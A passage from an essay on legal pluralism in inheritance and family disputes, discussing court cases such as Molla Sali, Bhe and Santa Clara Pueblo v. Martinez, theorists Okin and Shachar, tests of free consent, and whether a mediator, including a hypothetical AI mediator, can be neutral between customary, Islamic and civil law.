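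The European judges ruled for her unanimously. They reasoned that a woman whose non-Muslim husband had made the same will would have inherited everything. The widow had therefore been treated worse because of her husband's religion, and Greece had to justify the difference. Greece argued that it was protecting a minority and honouring its treaties. The judges answered that the treaties obliged Greece to respect the minority's customs but not to apply Islamic law, and that the Greek courts disagreed about whether applying it was compatible with equal treatment.

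The judges argued more generally that a state need not create a special legal regime for a religious group, but that if it does, it cannot protect the group's identity at the expense of members who choose not to follow the group's rules. They held that the choice of ordinary law is "completely free, provided it is informed", and that both the state and the other members must respect it. In a separate opinion, Judge Mits agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had paid too little attention to the widow's membership of the minority. He regarded protecting the minority as a legitimate aim, but thought Greece had failed to serve it by denying members a choice.

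Greece had already changed its law by the time of the judgment. Since January 2018 a mufti, an Islamic jurist, can decide a case about marriage, divorce or inheritance only if everyone concerned agrees. This protects a widow who objects, but it favors the civil code, which applies whenever the family disagrees. Under the same rule in West Sumatra, the widow and daughter could obtain 120 each by withholding their consent, and the son could fairly complain that they had chosen the law for him.

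The judgment does not bind Indonesia. The Greek case was also easier in one respect, because the husband had recorded which law he wanted. The man in West Sumatra left no will, so his heirs can only guess what he would have chosen, and each will probably guess in their own favour.

### When a custom disadvantages women

Vuyo Mgolombane, a South African carpenter, died in 2002 without a will. He had two daughters, born in 1994 and 2001, and lived with their mother in a temporary shelter outside Cape Town, on land he had bought for a house. Under the customary rule of male primogeniture, the eldest son inherits, and if there is no son, the dead man's father does. A magistrate therefore named Mgolombane's father, who lived far away in the Eastern Cape, as the only heir. The father planned to sell the land to pay for the funeral, which would have left the girls and their mother homeless.

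In *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others*, the majority of South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled for the girls. It struck down male primogeniture as a rule for inheriting property, along with a section of a 1927 statute that imposed "Black law and custom" on Africans because of their race. Langa (2004), writing for the majority, said that the constitution protects customary law and that a custom is not invalid just because it differs from the state's other laws. But custom, like all South African law, must comply with the Bill of Rights, and a rule that excluded women violated their rights to equality and dignity.

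Langa found that the heir's traditional duty of support could no longer justify the rule. In the past, an heir took over the dead man's duties as well as his property, and had to support everyone who had depended on him. But many heirs now lived apart from the widow and children and took the property without supporting anybody, and dependants were usually too poor to enforce the duty. Langa added that textbooks, statutes and judgments had preserved an official version of the custom while practice changed. In some families, widows were already taking over their husbands' land.

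The judges disagreed about what should replace the rule. Langa thought the court had too little evidence of living custom to rewrite it. He applied the ordinary inheritance statute until parliament acted, adjusting it for men with more than one wife. Justice Ngcobo agreed that excluding women was unconstitutional but wanted to keep the custom and remove the word "male", so that an eldest daughter could succeed. He feared that the statute would break up families. If both parents died and two adult children demanded their shares, the family home might have to be sold while younger children still lived in it. Ngcobo would have let the family agree on which law applied. If they could not agree, a magistrate would decide what was fair, considering who had helped to acquire the property and who depended on it.

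*Reflection on Bhe v Magistrate Khayelitsha* (Himonga, 2017) describes major areas in which Ngcobo's judgment agrees with field studies of living customary law. His approach would still leave a family uncertain until a magistrate had ruled, which matters to people who cannot wait.

Langa's question about duties is also useful in West Sumatra, where a mediator who asks only who owns the field will not learn whether the clan still supports relatives who fall on hard times. The clan's claim to the field is stronger if it does, and weaker if an uncle collects the rent and supports no one.

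The US Supreme Court reached a very different result in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978, available on Justia). Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo tribe in New Mexico, married a Navajo man in 1941. In 1939 the tribe had passed an ordinance that excluded from membership the children of women who married outsiders but admitted the children of men who did. Martinez's children grew up on the reservation and still lived there as adults. They could not vote in tribal elections, and if their mother died they would have no right to stay or to inherit her home.

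Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribes to give everyone within their jurisdiction the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge upheld the ordinance, reasoning that the people of Santa Clara should decide which traditions to keep because they had to live with the decision. An appeals court disagreed, noting that the ordinance was recent and a poor guide to who was culturally a Santa Claran.

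The Supreme Court held, in a majority opinion by Justice Marshall, that the tribe was immune from such suits and that the Act gave Martinez no right to sue the tribe's governor in federal court. It therefore did not decide whether the ordinance was fair. The only federal remedy Congress had written into the Act was habeas corpus, which lets a prisoner challenge detention. Marshall concluded that Congress had left out other remedies deliberately, because it wanted to strengthen tribal self-government as well as individual rights. This left tribal institutions to apply the Act's guarantees, so Martinez had to return to the tribe, which had already refused to change the rule.

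The courts in *Bhe* and *Martinez* were answering different questions, so it is misleading to treat the first as a victory for women and the second as a victory for custom. South Africa's constitution placed customary law under the same Bill of Rights as other law and gave judges the final say. In the United States, tribes were governing themselves before the constitution existed, and *Martinez* was about who could review their decisions. A person could think the Pueblo's ordinance unjust and still doubt that a federal judge should strike it down.

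*Martinez* also exposes a weakness in *Molla Sali*. A right to opt out gave the Greek widow what she needed because she wanted to be exempt from her group's rules, but it would not have helped the Martinez family, who wanted to belong to their group.

### Indigenous law as law

Canadian courts now sometimes treat Indigenous law as law that another body has the authority to interpret. In *Pastion v Dene Tha' First Nation* (Grammond, 2018), a Federal Court judge considered an election for chief in an Indigenous community. Joe Pastion lost by 158 votes to 129. A third candidate, who received 44 votes, allegedly did not live on a reserve, which the community's rules required. Pastion argued that the result was unsafe because those 44 votes exceeded the winning margin of 29. An appeal board of three elders rejected his complaint, and he asked the court to overturn their decision.

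Grammond wrote that Indigenous legal traditions "form part of the law of the land". A Canadian statute referred to the community's "custom", but it did not give the election rules their force. He preferred to call the rules "Indigenous legislation", because they were written and the community had adopted them itself. He asked only whether the elders' decision was reasonable, not whether he would have made the same one. He deferred to the elders because they knew the community and how it ran elections, and because self-government includes applying one's own laws as well as making them. On his reading, the elders had decided that Pastion should have objected straight after the nomination meeting. Grammond found that decision reasonable and ruled against Pastion.

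In a talk summarised by CRIDAQ (2021), a research centre in Quebec, Grammond described another form of recognition, customary adoption, in which an Indigenous authority issues a certificate and the state gives it legal effect. Canadian courts can still review Indigenous decisions but generally use this power with restraint.

How far this restraint would extend is unclear. Pastion complained that another candidate did not live on a reserve, and nobody claimed that the rules discriminated against women or endangered a child. We can therefore infer little from his case about what a Canadian judge would do with a rule like the Pueblo's. The case does support the narrower conclusion that a court can call Indigenous law "law" and still keep the power to review how people apply it.

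### Ontario's dispute over religious arbitration

Ontario had the most thorough public argument about consent. The province's Arbitration Act of 1991 let parties choose the rules an arbitrator would apply, and Jewish, Christian and Ismaili Muslim bodies had handled family disputes for years without much attention. In 2003 Syed Mumtaz Ali, a retired lawyer, announced a new Islamic Institute of Civil Justice to offer arbitration under Muslim personal law. Ali had argued that a Muslim who preferred secular family law could not claim to believe in Islam as a complete code of life. Opponents, including the Canadian Council of Muslim Women, feared that women who heard this would not feel free to refuse arbitration.

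The government asked Marion Boyd, a former attorney general of the province, to review the practice. Her December 2004 report, *Dispute Resolution in Family Law*, found no evidence that arbitration systematically discriminated against women. This was weak reassurance, since the awards were private and no good record of them existed. Boyd recommended that religious arbitration continue with more safeguards. Each party would get independent legal advice or expressly waive it, and arbitrators would question the parties separately about violence and unequal power. A religious arbitrator would also have to give the parties a written statement of the principles he or she applied.

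Boyd argued that adults may settle their own affairs, that believers should have the same freedom as others, and that the state can check whether a choice is informed and voluntary. The critics mostly accepted the first two points but disputed the third. A lawyer can spend an hour telling a woman what she is entitled to, but cannot change what her relatives will say when she gets home. Letting her waive the advice would make this worse, because the same relatives could press her to do so.

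In September 2005, Premier Dalton McGuinty rejected the recommendation and promised one law for all Ontarians. Under a 2006 amendment, a family arbitration award has legal effect only if the arbitrator applied exclusively the law of Ontario or another Canadian jurisdiction. The legislature also made independent legal advice compulsory and required the parties to agree to arbitrate after the dispute had arisen, so that nobody could be bound by an agreement made at the time of marriage. These last two requirements address part of the critics' worry and apply to religious and secular arbitration alike.

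Ontario's amendment removed religious arbitrators' power to impose an enforceable decision on someone who had agreed to arbitrate and then disliked the result. This was a narrower change than the slogans suggested. People can still ask an imam or a rabbi for advice, and a couple who reach a settlement with a religious mediator can write it into a separation agreement. The amendment also covers only matters that a marriage contract or separation agreement could deal with, so a dispute between a son and his cousins over a dead man's field would probably fall outside it. The difference between consent to a process and consent to an outcome matters most when an arbitrator can impose a decision, because people who agree to arbitrate accept terms that nobody yet knows, whereas those who sign a settlement have seen its terms.

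### Okin's argument against group rights

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin made the general case against such accommodation in a 1997 essay, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* The essay is about group rights, which are special rights or exemptions that help a minority preserve its way of life. Okin argued from four premises.

1. Much of what a culture regulates is home life, including marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance. Power to preserve a culture is therefore largely power over the home, and it affects women most.
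2. Most cultures have sought to let men control women. Okin included Western cultures but thought that many of them had moved further away from this.
3. Philosophers who would give group rights only to groups that respect their members' basic liberties look mainly at formal, public rules. They overlook the informal ways in which families teach girls to expect less.
4. People need more than a secure culture in order to respect themselves. They also need a decent place within it, so a girl whose culture ranks her below her brothers may gain little from its survival.

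Okin concluded that nobody should presume that a group right benefits all the group's members. She thought some women might be better off if their culture disappeared into the surrounding one or, preferably, reformed itself. She also wanted governments to hear from women, especially young women, before agreeing to anything with a group's leaders.

The second premise is the easiest to attack. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin judged religious traditions from outside and overlooked women who argue for equality from Islamic sources. In *Bhe*, Langa quoted the scholar Nhlapo, who found that African custom had always favoured men but that colonial rule exaggerated this by treating the male head of the household as the only person who could hold property. So a state produced some of what Okin would count against the culture.

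Minangkabau custom passes land through women, which seems to contradict the second premise of Okin's argument. Yet under the compromise that the region's leaders endorse, the dead man's widow and daughter do worst, while his nieces gain. The daughter may have land through her own mother's clan, which the table in the first section does not include. So it is hard to say whether custom is bad for women without asking which women, and what else they can rely on. The case gives more support to Okin's practical advice to consult the women affected than to her generalisation about cultures.

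### Shachar's proposal for shared jurisdiction

Ayelet Shachar, a legal and political theorist, accepted much of this criticism but rejected the choice it seemed to leave. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), she argued that telling a woman to leave if she dislikes her group's rules forces her to choose between her culture and her rights. Leaving is also hardest for those with the least money, education and support, who often fare worst under the rules. Julia Martinez was one of Shachar's main examples.

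Shachar's alternative, "transformative accommodation", divides authority over a dispute between the group and the state. People belong to both at once, and Shachar argued that neither needs to control the whole dispute. Family law has at least two separable functions. It determines status, such as who is married or who is a member, and it distributes property, support and the care of children. A religious body might therefore decide whether a couple are divorced under religious law while a state court divides their property. Neither would have a monopoly, because neither could settle the matter alone. At clearly defined points, members could also take an issue to the other authority if the one in charge had failed them. Shachar expected the risk of losing people in this way to push both authorities to treat them better.

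*AI v MT* resembles this arrangement and shows how hard it is to separate the two jobs. Only the court could make the award enforceable, but the wife also needed a get, which only her husband could give. In a less friendly case, a husband could refuse the get until his wife gave up money or time with the children, and so use his control over status to change the distribution. The sequence Baker set for that day in 2012 protected both parties from being cheated at the last step, but it did not address anything either might have conceded in the previous two years.

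The division is even harder to apply to clan land, because a person's rights in it depend on descent. If the clan decided who its members were and the state distributed property by the civil code, the clan would lose the land even though it still controlled membership. Shachar allowed the dividing line to differ between kinds of dispute, but somebody has to draw it, and the son and his cousins disagree about where it should go.

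Her prediction about competition is also uncertain. Keebet von Benda-Beckmann found that forums in West Sumatra compete for disputes, but for their own political ends. A council that wants more cases may try to please whoever decides where a family takes its disputes, and that may more often be an uncle than a niece.

### Does refusing recognition drive decisions out of sight?

Defenders of recognition reply to Okin, and to Ontario's legislature, that religious and customary bodies decide cases whether or not the state approves. Jo Chitlik makes this argument about Indonesia in *Beyond Recognition* (Canopy Forum, February 2026). In Aceh province, a *mukim* is a federation of villages whose head settles disputes by a mixture of custom and Islamic ethics. A 2008 provincial law lets it hear seventeen kinds of minor case, including domestic disputes, but it has no standard procedure, poor records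 and no regular route of appeal to the state's courts. Chitlik argues that keeping such forums at the margins does not stop people from using them, and shifts the legal risk onto those least able to bear it, such as women and the poor. She proposes referral routes to the courts, basic procedural safeguards and training.

England offers some evidence for this view. An independent review for the government, which the judges in *Molla Sali* quoted, reported in 2018 that sharia councils had no legal authority but still made decisions about Islamic divorce. A woman who needs a religious divorce to remarry within her community will go to whoever can grant one, even if the state refuses to enforce the council's rulings.

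This establishes that unrecognised forums survive, but not that refusing recognition sends more people to them or makes them harsher. Testing that would require comparing similar disputes before and after a change such as Ontario's, and private forums seldom keep the necessary records. Recognition also has a drawback that people who make this reply tend to overlook. If an unrecognised forum treats a woman unfairly, she can still ask a court to ignore its decision, provided that she knows this and can afford it. Once the state enforces such decisions, police and bailiffs can be used to make her comply.

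The case for recognition therefore depends on the safeguards that come with it. Baker's supervision of the beth din supports recognition, because the judge had asked what rules it applied and kept the power to refuse. The mukim has official recognition without that supervision, which may be worse for a vulnerable person than either a supervised forum or one with no official standing.

### A test of free consent

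Almost everyone in these disputes agrees that consent matters, and courts have set some conditions for it to be genuine. The European judges required an informed choice. Langa allowed South African families to divide an estate by agreement, but told officials to make sure that the agreement was genuine and that stronger relatives had not exploited weaker ones. Ontario also required legal advice and set a rule about timing. One can combine these requirements into four questions to ask each person separately.

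| What consent needs | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can she say what each system would give her, and what a court would enforce? | She knows only the figure that a relative gave her |
| A real alternative | If she refuses, who else can decide, how soon and at what price? | No other forum will hear her, or she cannot pay for it |
| A bearable cost of leaving | What would she lose besides the property in dispute? | Refusing could cost her home, her children or her place in the community |
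| No threat | Has anyone said or hinted that she will suffer if she refuses? | Her answer changes when a certain relative is present |

Suppose the daughter in West Sumatra says she accepts 70 from the house and nothing from the field. She should know that Islamic shares over both assets would give her 105 and the civil code would give her 120. She should also know that an Indonesian court would probably not award her the 120, because otherwise she may refuse a fair offer in the hope of getting it. Her real alternative is a religious court, where there may be a dispute over who owned the field, so she should compare 70 now with an uncertain 105 later, minus the cost of the case.

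The harm from leaving is harder to judge, because every family quarrel does some harm. If her cousins would be cold to her for a year, her consent can still be free. If she lives in a clan house and would have to move out, it is doubtful that her consent is free, and 35 is a small gain compared with a home. It makes sense to require stronger evidence of consent as the harm grows, and to prefer terms she can revisit. An agreement to let the cousins work the field for two years is safer than one that gives up her claim for good.

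A threat differs from a warning. An uncle who tells a woman that the court may find for the clan is giving her information, even if it frightens her. If he says that nobody will speak to her mother again unless she signs, he is threatening to punish her for using a right. Missing information can be supplied, but supplying it does not remove a threat, and an agreement made under threat should not go ahead.

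Religious duty is the most difficult case. The mother in *AI v MT* felt bound by her faith to accept the rabbis' ruling about her daughter. If a sense of duty made consent unfree, no devout person could ever consent to religious arbitration, which seems disrespectful to believers. It seems better to ask whether other people would punish the mother for refusing. Baker did not have to decide how free she was because he examined the child's interests himself, as a court can always do for a child.

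The test applies only to people who have a say in the matter and are giving up something of their own. Even if the widow, son and daughter all freely agreed to sell the field, their agreement would not settle the cousins' claim. Under adat, even the cousins may be unable to give up that claim, because the land belongs to the clan, including members not yet born.

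## Whether a mediator can be neutral between systems of norms

Someone outside the quarrel should ask each relative in private whether they consent freely, and families usually expect that person to be neutral. In a dispute between adat and Islamic law, what that means is not obvious. Mediators use the word "neutral" in several senses, and a mediator can be neutral in most of them while deciding the main question in one side's favor.

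### Four meanings of neutrality

In *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality*, Izumi (2010) reviewed textbooks and professional codes for mediators and found wide agreement that neutrality is essential but little agreement about what it is. Some writers treat it as a synonym for impartiality, while others use "impartiality" for how a mediator treats people and "neutrality" for the mediator's attitude to the result.

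The least controversial requirement is that a mediator have no stake in the dispute. A mediator should not stand to gain from the result or hide a tie to one of the parties. A mediator should also treat the parties alike by enforcing the ground rules equally, giving everyone a similar chance to speak and keeping personal prejudice out. Most writers add that a mediator should not steer the outcome, which on a strict reading rules out pressing people to settle at all.

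A separate requirement is that the mediator not favour one party's framework by describing the dispute in terms that make sense only if that party's system of norms applies. Izumi's review touches on this only in a footnote, which cites a 2009 study by Susan Douglas on "value neutrality", meaning the absence of any particular perspective on experience.

Suppose the West Sumatran family turns to an AI mediator. The mediator owns no land and has no relatives in the village. It sends everyone the same form, allows the same time to fill it in, and never suggests a figure. The form has lines for a name, a relationship to the deceased, and the share of the estate claimed. The widow, son and daughter can complete it easily. The dead man's nephew can state his relationship, but he has no honest answer for the last line. If he writes 120, he presents himself as an heir to his uncle's property, and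 he would receive nothing under either the Compilation or the Civil Code. If he leaves the line blank, he seems to have dropped his claim to the field.

This mediator has no stake, treats everyone alike and does not steer the parties, yet its form favors the son on whether the field belongs to the estate. Clan elders might write a form that asks for each person's lineage and who gave them permission to work the plot. That form would disadvantage the son, because he belongs to his mother's clan, not his father's.

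Mediators can also adopt one side's view of the facts. Izumi watched a small-claims mediation in Michigan in which a carpet cleaner wanted $500 from a married couple. He said their carpet had not dried because they had shut the basement door, and the husband said they had closed it only for a while. Each side spoke in a joint session and had a private session. Between these sessions, the two mediators remarked to each other that the couple had failed to keep the door open, and they did not explore the point with either side in private. Izumi suspected that the couple's Asian descent and accents had influenced the mediators. Three colleagues attributed the mediators' conduct to poor technique, lack of time or an ordinary judgement about who was more believable, and one case is not enough to tell who was right. Under any of these explanations, the mediators adopted one side's account even though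 both sides had the same sessions.

### Waldman's three models

Mediators have argued for decades about whether they should bring in outside standards. Waldman (1997), in *Identifying the Role of Social Norms in Mediation*, distinguished three models by how the mediator handles social norms, the standards, legal and otherwise, by which people judge whether a result is acceptable. Irvine (2013), in *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?*, gives the example of a quarrel with a builder over a foundation. Whether the foundation is safe depends on industry or local authority standards, whether the price is fair depends on the market, and what the contract means depends on law. Parties in mediation choose the result and often the criteria for judging it.

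In norm-generating mediation, the mediator invites the parties to set their own standards. If two neighbours agree that a reasonable person turns the music off at ten, the mediator needs no other standard. In West Sumatra, the mediator would offer no rules and would ask each relative what arrangement would be fair and why. The family might invent an arrangement that no system prescribes. For example, the cousins could keep working the field and give the widow a third of the harvest for life, which could suit her well.

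But the model mostly helps those who arrive with knowledge or authority. A daughter cannot use the figure of 105 in bargaining if she has never heard that Islamic shares over both assets would give her that much. When a senior uncle states the custom with confidence, the others may adopt it as their own idea. As Irvine explains, Waldman recognised that leaving the norms to the parties can be dangerous when one has coercive power over another, or when people had to fight hard for the law in question.

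In norm-educating mediation, the mediator tells the parties which norms bear on their dispute but does not encourage them to adopt any. Waldman saw divorce mediation as the typical case, in which a couple learn what the law provides and may then agree on something else. Similarly, Article 183 of the Compilation lets heirs depart from their shares once they know them.

The daughter gains from this model because nobody can now keep the figures from her. How much anyone else gains depends on which rules the mediator teaches. Teaching only the Compilation favours the son, and teaching only adat favours the cousins. If the mediator also teaches the civil code, the widow can argue for a new figure of 120, though a court would probably not award it.

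In norm-advocating mediation, the result has to include certain norms. Waldman found this model in disputes over medical ethics, the environment, zoning and discrimination. Her summary describes a mediator who argues for including the norms, while Irvine describes one who insists on it. A mediator who only argues can fail to persuade the parties and still help them sign an agreement, but one who insists may have to stop the mediation.

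If a mediator requires equal treatment of sons and daughters, and the family otherwise follows the compromise that gives the field to the clan, the widow still takes 30 from the house, and the children take 105 each instead of 140 for the son and 70 for the daughter. If a second mediator requires Islamic shares over everything, the daughter also receives 105, but her extra 35 comes from her cousins' field instead of from her brother. A third mediator, who requires that clan land stay whole, protects the cousins but doesn't help the daughter. All three mediators are advocating norms, and each could sincerely claim to be protecting someone vulnerable.

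### Whose norms?

Waldman's models specify how much weight a mediator should give to norms, but not whose norms to use. This gap is hardly noticeable in the disputes for which she developed them, because a divorcing couple usually live under one divorce law and a mediator in a disability case can point to a statute. In West Sumatra, however, the relatives disagree about which norms are relevant.

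One mediator can also use different models for different questions without noticing. The AI mediator with the form was norm-generating about shares, since it let people claim whatever share they liked. It was closer to norm-advocating about ownership, because nobody could complete the form without accepting that there was a single estate.

Teaching all the systems is better than teaching one, but the mediator still has to choose, for example, whether to teach the older adat, which gives the cousins the house as well as the field, or the later compromise. The choice of units also matters. If the mediator writes each system's result as a sum of money per person, the field appears as 120 that the cousins "get", as if they could spend it.

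A mediator might instead hold the parties only to norms that every system accepts. All the systems presumably prohibit forging a deed, but the son and his cousins already know that. The more strictly a mediator keeps to shared norms, the less those norms help settle the dispute over the field.

### The argument that every framing takes a side

A sceptic can go further and argue that no mediator could avoid the problem, however careful.

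1. To help people talk, a mediator has to frame their dispute, which means describing what it is about.
2. A description needs categories, such as "estate", "heir" or "owner".
3. Every category comes from some normative system.
4. Using a system's categories favours the party who relies on that system.

It would follow that every framing favours somebody, and that neutrality between frameworks is impossible.

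Research on actual sessions suggests that when a mediator stays quiet and lets the parties frame the dispute, whoever speaks first often ends up framing it. For *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) taped more than 30 sessions at community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. In 24 of 30 cases, the second person to speak only refuted or denied the first person's story. Cobb and Rifkin inferred that much of the time one speaker never establishes a legitimate position.

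If the son speaks first and says that his father left a house and a field, his cousin will naturally answer that the field was not his father's, which sounds like an objection to the son's story. Had the cousin spoken first, he could have described a clan that has farmed the land for generations and lent it to one of its men, and the son would have had to explain why a borrower's child should keep it. Cobb and Rifkin therefore see neutrality as a paradox, because the word suggests detachment but the practice requires the mediator to step in.

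The count of 24 supports the first premise, that someone always frames the dispute. A mediator who declines to frame it still chooses who will. The count does not establish that second speakers got worse settlements, and some of them may have denied an accusation because it was false.

The second premise is hard to deny, because even a mediator who points at the field and asks who planted it last year relies on ideas of a field and of planting.

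That question also shows why the third premise is too strong. "His niece planted it last year" belongs to no legal system, and relatives can agree that it is true while disagreeing about who owns the land. But a mediator is a poor judge of which words are neutral in this way. *Navigating the Unchartered Waters of Cross-Cultural Conflict Resolution Education* (Loode, 2011) describes a workshop that Loode ran with senior members of Aboriginal organisations in Australia. Loode asked them to rank some ideas by "voting", thinking of it as a technical step, and the room went silent. One participant explained that the word stood for a white man's process and centuries of oppression, and that it conflicted with their own practice of deciding by consensus.

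The fourth premise fails when a mediator uses both sides' categories conditionally, giving one result if the father owned the field and another if the clan did. Both descriptions are then available, and the mediator has not chosen between them. A loaded word also does less damage if the people it disadvantages notice and replace it.

The sceptic's conclusion is still partly right, because mediation itself depends on the idea that the people in the room can settle the matter by agreeing. An elder may believe that nobody alive can bargain away clan land, and a strict believer may think that God has fixed the shares. A mediator can respect these views and look for terms that fit them, but must still seek a settlement by agreement. Complete neutrality between frameworks is therefore impossible, but some framings may still be less partial than others, and it can be worth looking for a fairer one.

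### Taking the framework from the parties

If outsiders bring loaded categories with them, they might do better to start with the parties' own. *Preparing for Peace*, a 1995 book by the peace scholar John Paul Lederach, contrasts two ways of training people to resolve conflicts. In prescriptive training, an expert demonstrates a finished model and has people practise it in role plays. In elicitive training, the method comes from the participants. According to Loode, they describe real conflicts and how people around them respond, and develop their own terms for this. They then judge what works, adapt their approach, and try out the result.

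In one of Lederach's exercises, quoted in culture-of-peace.info's *Role of Trainers*, people recall a problem they had with someone else and think about whom they would have gone to for help. They then discuss why they chose that person and what they would expect. In the Minangkabau family, the son might name a religious teacher and his cousins their senior uncle. A mediator would learn from those answers whose interpretation each side trusts, before anyone mentioned law.

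Loode saw what happens without this step in a mediation course in Australia, where a newly arrived foreign student had to play a neighbour in a quarrel about an overhanging tree. In the script, the neighbours had gone to a mediation centre. The student struggled with the part because people at home would have asked a relative or someone from the same street to help, and bringing in an outsider would have shamed everyone. The centre was presumably meant as a background detail.

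Lederach was writing about training, but Loode thinks many of the same lessons apply to mediation across cultures. A mediator, like a trainer, arrives with a procedure. The Program on Negotiation's *Is Cross-Cultural Conflict Resolution Education Collaborative Enough?* reports that Coleman, Phan and Kukreja found elicitive training tended to be more effective and culturally sensitive, while prescriptive training saved time and money, at least in the short term. An organisation that handles thousands of small disputes will be tempted by the cheaper method.

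The elicitive method also has risks. Loode warns that it can legitimise the power of whichever group gets to describe local practice. If a mediator asks how the clan settles land disputes and the uncles answer, the mediator may never hear what the nieces think of the uncles. Workshop participants often want to learn something new as well, and a facilitator who only asks questions disappoints them.

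At a workshop in Vanuatu, facilitators wrote customary chiefs' knowledge on sheets of paper and stuck them to the wall. The chiefs asked where the knowledge would go, how the facilitators would use it, and what the chiefs would get in return. Local co-facilitators reassured them that the sheets would still be there in the morning. If an AI mediator records what elders tell it about clan land, the elders are likely to ask the same questions, which would be harder to answer.

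The method has a more basic limit in West Sumatra. It keeps outsiders from imposing their categories on a community, but the son and his cousins belong to the same society and would describe the field differently. After eliciting their frameworks, the mediator would have two good descriptions of the field but no way to choose between them.

### Pressure and unequal power

Neutrality can also fail because one party cannot make use of the chance to speak. Trina Grillo, a law professor and practising mediator, made this case about family mediation in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). She argued that compulsory mediation without lawyers harmed women and members of minorities and gave them a false sense of power. She also argued that some mediators were not neutral, and that some could not or would not deal with women's emotions, including reasonable anger.

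Anger can be a way of objecting to a framing. Suppose a niece who has worked the field for twenty years sees it listed as her cousin's inheritance and starts shouting. A mediator who asks her to calm down and be constructive is treating her objection as bad behaviour. Her cousin finds it easy to stay polite because the list already follows his framework.

Defenders of compulsory mediation replied that it was better to correct such faults than to abandon mediation where it had proved useful. This is a good answer to the objection that lawyers are absent, because a change of rules can fix that. It is less convincing about a mediator's discomfort with anger, which no rule can easily remove.

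Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, drew on a study of community mediation to question whether neutrality was desirable at all, and suggested that treating it as an ideal leads people to overlook the harm the standard itself may do. If an uncle and a niece in a dispute over a field each get ten minutes to speak, and she is afraid to contradict him, the equal time mostly benefits him. A mediator might reasonably see her alone first and for longer. That would breach a strict rule of treating the parties alike, but it might be the only way to hear her account, so equal treatment can conflict with neutrality between frameworks. Izumi notes that some mediators think they should ensure only a fair process, while others think they may or must treat people unequally to allow for differences in power, money or education.

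### How peace mediators rank norms

Mediators in wars face a more severe version of Waldman's problem, because governments and campaigners want the agreement to include norms that the fighters may reject. Hellmüller, Palmiano Federer and Zeller interviewed 22 mediators and mediation experts in 2014 for the Swiss research institute swisspeace (*The Role of Norms in International Peace Mediation*, 2015).

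Hellmüller and her co-authors call a norm settled if anyone who departs from it has to justify doing so, as with the bans on slavery and genocide, and definitional if a process without it would no longer count as mediation. Their two main examples of definitional norms are the right to life, since mediation is an alternative to killing, and the consent of the parties. They found that neutrality, in the sense of having no decided views, is neither settled nor definitional. Many mediators hold strong opinions or work under a mandate full of principles, and feel no need to apologise for it. They care more about impartiality, by which they mean running a balanced process.

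When the mediators had to choose, they put stopping the killing and keeping the parties' consent first. They valued including all the main groups, largely because they expected this to strengthen consent and reduce violence. They were more willing to leave gender equality, justice for past crimes and democratic reform until later, or to other negotiations. Several described partial amnesties as a lesser evil. One interviewee recalled a peace agreement that openly disregarded human rights to end a war, and thought this was completely correct. People who supported mediation from a distance were more inclined to want the right values in the agreement from the start, because a country would refer back to it for years.

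These are mediators' accounts of their own work, with no interviews of the warring parties. Five of the 22 interviewees came from Norway's foreign ministry, so the ranking may not hold for mediators elsewhere. The reasons for it also apply poorly to a family. Delay in a war kills people, which is a powerful argument for settling now and leaving rights until later, but nobody is dying in the dispute over the rice field. Nepal could also go on negotiating its constitution after its peace agreement, whereas the daughter is unlikely to get another chance to claim her rights once the family has sold the house.

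The interviewees' attitude to their own norms applies better to AI mediation. They stressed that mediators should be open about the norms they bring from their upbringing and from the organisation that sends them. For example, a United Nations mediator cannot support terms that violate the UN Charter, while one from a private organisation has no such formal limit. If the parties want something the mediator cannot accept, the interviewees thought the mediator had little choice but to withdraw. The parties can look for another mediator if this one pushes too hard. Hellmüller and colleagues also found that mediators bring in norms through the choice of participants and agenda, so mediators would have to be open about these choices as well as their principles.

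### Disclosed framing that each side can contest

Even if mediators cannot promise to work without a framework of norms, they can promise to disclose the one they use and to let each side contest it. This standard is weaker than neutrality, but people can check whether a mediator has met it.

In West Sumatra the mediator might admit to having called the field part of the estate, and explain that this is the son's description, whereas his cousins say the clan only lent it to his father. The mediator could propose calling it "the field" until they settle the point, and ask whether any other word seems wrong to them, or whether anyone is missing who should be present. Irvine suggests similar openness about Waldman's models. A mediator could ask clients whether they want to hear about outside norms, would rather supply their own, or are happy for the mediator to ensure compliance with some important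 ones. Where the parties appeal to several systems, the mediator also has to ask whose norms they have in mind.

Disclosure is not enough. A mediator who announces that the civil code will be the starting point, and then never departs from it, has warned the cousins but still ruled against them. Their objection must be able to change something, such as the form, the agenda, the guest list or the rules that the mediator explains. In Loode's workshop, objecting changed the procedure. The participants dropped the secret ballot, stated their choices aloud and discussed them, and eventually accepted the computer's ranking as their consensus.

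Those participants held senior positions and had a facilitator who invited criticism. Most people in mediation are less forthcoming. Garcia, Vise and Whitaker report in *Disputing Neutrality* that people who think a mediator is biased rarely tell the mediator, and very rarely during the session. The researchers videotaped one such accusation only by luck, while studying small-claims hearings. A mediator therefore cannot take silence as acceptance. It is better to ask each side separately and to offer a specific alternative, because "would you call this your uncle's land or the clan's?" is easier to answer than "am I being fair?"

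Mediators may also fail to recognise their own framework. The mediators Cobb and Rifkin interviewed thought that mediation needed some standards of fairness but could not name them, so they could not disclose them either. A partial remedy is to have each side describe the dispute before the mediator does, and to ask the second speaker for their own account instead of a reply to the first. If the mediator's summary then uses a word that only one side used, or that neither did, the mediator may have found an assumption to disclose.

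A mediator can set some limits that aren't open to challenge, such as refusing to proceed under threats or to let parents bargain away a child's protection, provided that everyone knows these limits at the start. The procedure for objecting also comes from some system of norms, so a party may object to that too. The cousins might say that only the clan's elders can discuss the field, and that no relative should have to defend it in front of a stranger. The mediator could invite the elders, or leave the field out and work on the house. If the son refuses both, the mediator should tell the family that they have no agreed way to discuss the field, rather than pick one for them.

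## How chatbots choose a legal framework without saying so

A chatbot may not disclose which legal framework it is using, and parties cannot contest a framework they do not know about. Researchers have begun to test which country's law chatbots assume when a user does not specify one.

### Silent and declared defaults

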